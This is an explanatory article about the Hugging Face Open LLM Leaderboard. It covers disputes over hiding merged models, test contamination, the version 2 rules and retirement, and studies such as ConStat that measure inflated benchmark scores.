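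This work stalled in early 2024. In *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*, TNTOutburst asked what had happened to the many suggestions from December. The maintainers had paused work on contamination while they released a new evaluation program, and said they were "stretched quite thin" and hoping to hire an intern.

An easier measure was to warn people before they submitted a model. *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard* suggested that some model authors never read the forum and merged the top-scoring models without knowing that these might be contaminated. It proposed adding a few sentences to the submission page to reach them. Hugging Face updated its help pages but postponed adding more about contamination until after the release of version 2.

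### The dispute over hiding merges

Hiding merges also affected people who had labelled them honestly. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 complained that they had reached first place several times without most people seeing it. The leaderboard hid merges by default, along with flagged and deleted models, which made merging look like misconduct. gate369 wanted Hugging Face either to show merges or to hide trained mixture-of-experts models as well.

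Phil337 replied that merges' scores could not be trusted. In their own tests, a Mistral 7B fine-tune called Einstein v4, which averaged 66.7 on the leaderboard, performed about as well as merges averaging around 76. Phil337 suspected that each parent model contributed a little contamination and that merging combined it. But they regretted the stigma attached to merges, and said their own favourite model was one.

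Fourrier's reply was mostly about lineage. Someone who fine-tunes a Llama model knows the base model and what is in the fine-tuning data, but nobody can reconstruct the history of merges of merges of deleted models. She often saw people merge several models trained on almost the same dataset. Because people couldn't know what data their merges contained, they could easily contaminate one by accident. After a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, she said, good test results often didn't carry over to actual use.

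She had given a more practical reason in adamo1139's discussion, saying that most visitors wanted a model to use or fine-tune and that she believed they weren't interested in merges whose data and licences were hard to trace. Another user there added that even a good merge contains no new dataset or training method, so a ranking full of merges gives visitors little information about which methods work.

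Fourrier's argument justifies hiding merges with long or missing histories, but it is weaker for a merge of two well-documented fine-tunes, which the filter also hid. The argument also applies to long chains of fine-tunes, which the filter did not hide. She presented her point about actual use as an observation and gave no measurements. Still, with thousands of entries and a small team, Hugging Face could not judge each merge separately. Before she replied, gate369 had concluded that the contamination came from merging models that were themselves merges, and that people should choose the parents more carefully.

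In the discussion of the leaked datasets, a user who disliked the suspicion that came with hiding models suggested a less harsh approach. The leaderboard could display the original fine-tunes behind each merge, which would also credit teams like Starling's. Fourrier really liked the idea but wasn't sure it was feasible.

Hugging Face repeated the warning about scores in its general guidance. According to its *Leaderboards documentation*, merged models tend to have scores that overstate their actual performance. Its *FAQ* for version 2 gives a milder warning that the better test results of merges and moerges don't always carry over to real-world use.

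### The rules of version 2

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests. Besides the leaks, the old ones had become too easy and some contained errors.

| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions like those in MMLU, but with ten options instead of four and more reasoning |
| GPQA | Doctoral-level science questions written to be hard for non-experts |
| MuSR | Problems of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
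| MATH, level 5 | The hardest questions from a set of school competition problems |
| IFEval | Instructions that software can check, such as including a certain keyword |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks, including logic, arithmetic and detecting sarcasm |

Hugging Face chose tests that it believed were still largely free of contamination. People had to request access to GPQA, which made leaks less likely, but the other five tests could end up in fine-tuning data just as GSM8K had. Fourrier had told gate369 that Hugging Face was studying options including private or rotating questions, but version 2 used neither.

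It also corrected the scores for guessing:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Suppose model A scores 52 on a test with two options per question, where random guessing scores 50 on average, and 0 on a test with written answers. Model B scores 40 on the first and 10 on the second. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. After the correction, A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40 becomes 0 because it is below chance. The averages become 2 and 5, so B leads.

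To handle the large number of entries, Hugging Face also let logged-in users vote on waiting models and evaluated those with the most votes first, instead of going in order of submission. This made it harder to fill the queue with near-copies, though it presumably favoured authors who already had a following.

The maintainers also introduced a list called "maintainer's choice", and visitors could press a button to see only the models on it. It included models from large companies such as Meta and Google, research groups such as EleutherAI, and some individual users, and Hugging Face gave them priority for evaluation. Many of the models evaluated under version 1 had few users, and some high-ranking ones had gone through more than 20 successive fine-tunes and merges. A user had suggested a curated ranking during version 1, but Fourrier had said the team didn't have the capacity to run one with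 the community.

Missing tags did not affect the list, because it was based on who had made a model rather than on its metadata. But a newcomer with a good model had to persuade the maintainers to add it.

### Mislabelled merges and the end of the leaderboard

For everyone else, version 2 still relied on authors to label merges. In late 2024, fblgit reported in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that people were submitting models as unmerged even when the models' own pages described them as merges. fblgit gave Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-32b as an example and said there were more in the top 50. fblgit, who also competed on the leaderboard, argued that running a script on two downloaded models was very different from a full training session.

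The maintainers agreed and offered to flag any models that fblgit could name. But fblgit didn't think a model that wasn't contaminated should be flagged, and only wanted the model's label corrected. A flag could mean either that a model was contaminated with test data or that its metadata was missing a word. A year after the first merge tags, the maintainers still depended on users to find the mistakes.

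Computing time also remained short. In January 2025, T145 asked in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?* about a growing backlog, and the maintainers answered that the cluster was full.

On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw, who worked at Hugging Face, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". In the post, burtenshaw recommended several rankings run by others, starting with Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote. burtenshaw thought sharing the work this way was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

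One user replied angrily that people who trained their own models now had no way to compare them with others. Fourrier had once said that one of the leaderboard's three main uses was free testing for people without the necessary computers. The user also suspected that the lists of best models had been sponsored or reserved for friends, but the only evidence they gave was that their own Mistral 7B model had been left out.

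## Whether the higher scores meant better models

A model can climb the leaderboard because it has improved, because its training data contained test questions, or because its author made many variants and kept the one that happened to score highest. More than one of these can be true of the same model. Real improvement should carry over to new questions of the same kind and, ideally, to other tests of the same ability. Memorised answers and lucky results on the old questions don't help with new ones, so testing a model on new questions can reveal that its score was inflated, but not which of the two inflated it.

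### Picking the luckiest variant

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. The standard error of a 74.5% score is √(0.745 × 0.255 / 1,319) = 0.012, or about 1.2 points, which is roughly how much the score would move if the test used a different set of equally hard questions. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. If someone made 100 equally good models whose errors were independent, the top score would therefore be about 3 points too high on average.

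Luck raises the top score less when the merges share parents, because they mostly get the same questions right and wrong. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the gain from luck is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 would look only 1.5 points better.

The gain in the average score is smaller still, because bad luck on one test often offsets good luck on another. If all six tests had a standard error of 1.2 points, the average would have one of about 0.5. The best of 100 variants would then gain 1.2 points from luck if the variants' errors were independent, or 0.6 if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. This much luck can't explain the rise of more than 12 points from Mistral 7B to NeuralMarcoro14, but it could easily decide first place when the leaders were 0.2 points apart. It can also build up, because people made new models from the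 top-scoring ones.

Labonne's AutoMerger combined top leaderboard models at random. One of its SLERP merges, YamshadowExperiment28-7B, ranked first among 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard in April 2024. According to *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*, it ranked only ninth among the automatic merges on another leaderboard, YALL, although the scores there were very close. In *YamshadowExperiment28-7B*, Labonne (2024) advised people to use the model with caution because its first place was probably a sign of overfitting to the tests.

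### How ConStat predicts a score

The most careful test of top leaderboard models is in *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024). *ConStat* defines a model as contaminated if it scores higher on a test than its results on similar questions would predict. This covers leaked test questions, but also lucky selection and anything else that raises one score without a matching gain elsewhere.

The method needs a reference test that resembles the original. The researchers ran about 20 models from established developers on both tests and added a random guesser. They sorted the scores on each test separately, paired the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and fitted a smooth curve through the pairs. This curve corrects for one test being harder than the other. For a suspect model, they used the curve to turn its reference score into a predicted score on the original test:

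inflation = actual score − predicted score

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, so the curve predicts that it will score 37% on the original. It scores 72% instead, so its score is inflated by 35 percentage points. Repeating the calculation with random resamples of the models and questions gives a margin of error.

The researchers used three kinds of reference test. For the first two, they had GPT-4 Turbo reword the original questions and write about 1,000 new ones in the same style for each test. The third kind was existing tests of similar abilities: MathQA for GSM8K, the science test SciQ for ARC, and the word-prediction test LAMBADA for HellaSwag.

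The ConStat paper tested its method on 61 models trained on half of a test's questions, or on rewordings of them, with the other half held back. Using new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98% of these models, while the detector that leaderboard users had been running on suspicious models caught 16%. ConStat's estimates of how much the training had inflated scores also closely matched the actual difference in scores between the two halves.

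### What ConStat found

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the top three 7-billion-parameter models on the leaderboard as of 4 May 2024: Experiment26-7B by yam-peleg, Mistroll-7b-v2.2 by BarraHome and multi_verse_model by MTSAIR. The table gives the estimated inflation for Experiment26, in points. The results for the other two models were within 2 points of these.

| Test | Score | Against reworded questions | Against new questions | Against a different test |
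|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.5 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 29.7 |
| ARC | 72.4 | −3.8 | −0.5 | 22.4 |
| HellaSwag | 88.6 | 1.4 | −3.3 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | −1.4 | 1.4 | – |

Rewording the questions made no significant difference on any test, so the models had not simply memorised the exact wording. Compared with scores on new questions, only the GSM8K scores were significantly inflated, by 7 to 8 points for all three models, with a lower bound of about 3. The researchers found the same pattern in their own trials when they trained models on reworded test questions: scores held up on rewordings but were lower on new questions.

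That would fit the suspicions about MetaMath, but the base model would explain it at least as well. Mistral 7B's own GSM8K score was inflated by 8 points when compared with new questions, but not when compared with reworded ones. All three leaderboard models have the Mistral architecture, so they may have inherited the problem instead of picking it up through merging or fine-tuning.

Dekoninck and colleagues suggest selection as a cause of the inflated scores, because the leaderboard had thousands of entries and people often chose merge settings by their test scores. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce 7 points of inflation, since the best of 7,400 equally good models with independent errors would gain only about 4.5 points on GSM8K. But the true inflation could be as low as 3 points, and several rounds of selection could inflate scores more than a single round would.

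The gaps against different tests are much larger. ConStat classes gaps of this kind as the mildest type of contamination and warns that small differences between tests can matter. For example, GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while MathQA requires an immediate choice between answers. Microsoft's Phi-2 showed a gap of 39 points between those two. That difference doesn't explain the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, which were larger than any other clearly significant gaps ConStat found on those tests.

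The score each reference test predicts is the actual score minus the inflation. Comparing Experiment26 with Mistral 7B and Mistral AI's instruction-tuned version of it shows how far Experiment26's gains carried over.

| Model | GSM8K score | Predicted from new questions | Predicted from MathQA | ARC score | Predicted from new questions | Predicted from SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.0 | 30.8 | 46.8 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
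| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 51.0 |
| Experiment26 | 74.5 | 66.9 | 44.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 50.1 |

Experiment26 was far ahead of both other models on new questions in the style of GSM8K and ARC, so most of its improvement on these two tests didn't depend on having seen the questions. But judging by MathQA and SciQ, it was no better than Mistral AI's version. The MathQA predictions have a margin of more than 10 points, so the small differences in that column aren't meaningful. The model seems to have become much better at the kinds of questions on the leaderboard without becoming much better at mathematics or science in general.

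ConStat did not cover TruthfulQA or Winogrande, the tests with the best-documented leaks, including the deliberate leak in Garrulus and Turdus. It therefore provides little evidence of how much those leaks contributed to the average score.

### Whether the three models were merges

None of the three models is documented as a merge, and none had the merge tag. Yam-peleg's model page, *Experiment26-7B*, describes an experiment with "a new training / evaluation pipeline" and lists no parent models. The page for Mistroll, reproduced in *Mistroll-7B-v2.2-GGUF*, has nearly the same text and adds that the model was trained with two common fine-tuning tools. The description of multi_verse_model, which adamksn copied in *multi_verse_model-7B-GGUF*, mentions only a "cutting-edge training method".

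This may be because the leaderboard hid labelled merges by default. If the researchers used the default view, they would have seen only unmerged models and unlabelled merges. The three models also had almost identical results, with GSM8K scores of 74.53, 74.53 and 74.68. They are probably closely related, so they count as little more than one case.

Yam-peleg asked Hugging Face to suspend the scores of a series of 7-billion-parameter models. In the discussion *Temporary removal of models for investigation*, the maintainers agreed and asked for links to the relevant files, but none arrived and they closed the discussion without suspending the scores. Another user later asked whether the models were safe to use in merges and fine-tunes, since people had already built other models on them, but nobody answered.

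### Whether inflated scores changed the ranking

A leaderboard with inflated scores can still rank models correctly if all the scores are inflated by the same amount. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether inflation changed the rankings, using ConStat's published answers from 47 public models on ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. They ranked the models by their scores on the original questions, then by their scores on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means the same order, and no model moved more than 3 places. With new questions instead of reworded ones, the correlation was 0.972.

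To show that its method could find a problem, the study added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking. The most heavily contaminated one fell 17 places on the reworded questions. Among the 47 public models, only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and test showed a clear advantage on both comparisons, and all three involved large Qwen or Yi models.

Xiao and Cheng name only model families, but their 47 models probably include the three from the leaderboard, because ConStat's tables list 46 models with those three and only 43 without them. Even so, the result is weak evidence about merges. The 47 models range from under 2 billion to over 100 billion parameters and differ widely in ability, so their order is hard to change. At the top of the leaderboard, dozens of similar models were separated by fractions of a point, and a small advantage could move a model many places.

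The study would also have missed the inflation that ConStat found. It counted a case only if the model had an advantage on the original questions over both the reworded and the new ones. On GSM8K, the three leaderboard models had an advantage only over the new ones. Like ConStat, the study leaves out TruthfulQA and Winogrande. Its conclusion is reasonable for well-known models of very different strengths, but it doesn't show that the leaderboard ranked merges correctly.

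### What users noticed

People who used the merges disagreed about them, partly because they wanted different things. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, the user Slayery said go-bruins-v2.1.1 was better than every other 7-billion-parameter model they had tried, even though Hugging Face had flagged it. Slayery used it to write surveys and dialogue, and thought it was unusually good at humour and at recognising emotions. They had also liked MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, one of the merges in the Marcoroni line.

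Phil337 agreed that go-bruins was good, but put its real score at around 66 instead of 75. They thought that popular fine-tunes such as Zephyr and OpenHermes each failed badly at something, like storytelling or long conversations, while merges like go-bruins didn't fail badly at anything. However, the merges were worse than their parents at logic and code. Mixtral Instruct, which averaged 72.6 on the leaderboard, got most of Phil337's hard questions right, while every Mistral 7B model, including go-bruins, got nearly all of them wrong.

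Some people who made merges also thought the models had improved. In the discussion of *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, fblgit wrote that there was "a real AI intelligence improvement across these models" and that users knew it. fblgit wanted Hugging Face to replace GSM8K and run the models again rather than flag the top 50. Labonne wanted the contaminated merges flagged but thought they seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models.

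In yam-peleg's discussion *Requested to temporary hide the models from the leaderboard*, a tester who had spent hours with Experiment26 found it "both uniquely good and bad" and doubted that anyone had contaminated it on purpose. The tester said it would make obvious mistakes and then reject all correction, and suspected that this stubbornness raised its TruthfulQA score. That is possible but speculative, because TruthfulQA doesn't involve challenging a model's answers. In *what are these experiments?*, Jawad complained that many top-ranked models failed when asked to extract data in a fixed format or call other programs, and that this only became clear on large amounts of data.

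None of this is controlled evidence. Phil337 did most of the testing with their own questions and knew which model was answering, and Slayery didn't publish any comparisons. But the two sides could both be right, since a merge can be more pleasant and well-rounded to chat with than its parent models and still be far weaker than Mixtral on hard questions. The leaderboard's six tests measured mostly knowledge and reasoning, so a preference for a merge in conversation doesn't justify its rank above Mixtral.

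### The second version as a new test

Version 2 tested all models on new questions. Hugging Face compared the old top ten with the new ranking and named five models that had roughly kept their places. Four were official releases from large developers: Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and Command R+. The fifth was Smaug-72B, which the company Abacus.AI had made by further training another team's fine-tune. It came sixth in the new ranking, so a repeatedly fine-tuned model could still do well on new questions.

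Other models moved by as many as 59 places, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Contamination doesn't explain all of this movement, because version 2 also tested different abilities, corrected for guessing and fixed the GSM8K error that had given some wordy models a zero. Several of those models now did well on MATH. Some models with high GSM8K scores got almost nothing on MATH, which leaked GSM8K questions, the much harder problems or the strict answer format could explain. The first version 2 ranking also covered mainly models that the maintainers had chosen, so the lack of merges in its top ten doesn't mean that merges had failed the new tests.

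In January 2025, sometimesanotion announced that Lamarck-14B-v0.7 had reached a leaderboard average of 41.22. This put it first among models with 14 billion parameters and eighth among all models of up to 70 billion. sometimesanotion had built it by merging many fine-tunes with custom tools around mergekit. Six months earlier, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model five times as large, had led the new leaderboard with 43.02.

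Lamarck's rank is good evidence that merges could compete without the leaked questions of version 1, but weaker evidence that merging itself made the model better. Base models had improved since version 1, and sometimesanotion's post doesn't compare Lamarck with the models it was merged from. The questions in most of the new tests had also always been public, and model makers could again try many variants and keep the best.

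### Merging without picking winners

One way to remove the effect of selection is to merge models at random and report the average result. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) did this in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, using four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For each base model, they collected 12 public fine-tunes with different purposes. They merged 15 random groups of each size (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tunes), as well as all 12 together, and compared six merging methods on 16 tests.

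Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably produced models that beat both the base model and every individual fine-tune. It needed a moderate number of fine-tunes, and the average gain was generally less than 1%. Models merged with TIES, which is supposed to reduce interference between fine-tunes, scored close to the base model.

This suggests that merging can bring a real improvement, but usually a small one. It doesn't show how much the leaderboard's merges gained, because the people who made them chose parents that already scored well and mostly used SLERP, which the study didn't test. Goddard and colleagues' merge of Meditron and Llama 2 chat had scored 2 points higher on MMLU than its better parent, so a well-matched pair can do better than a random group. But merging alone was not a good explanation when a merge beat its parents by several points on the leaderboard.
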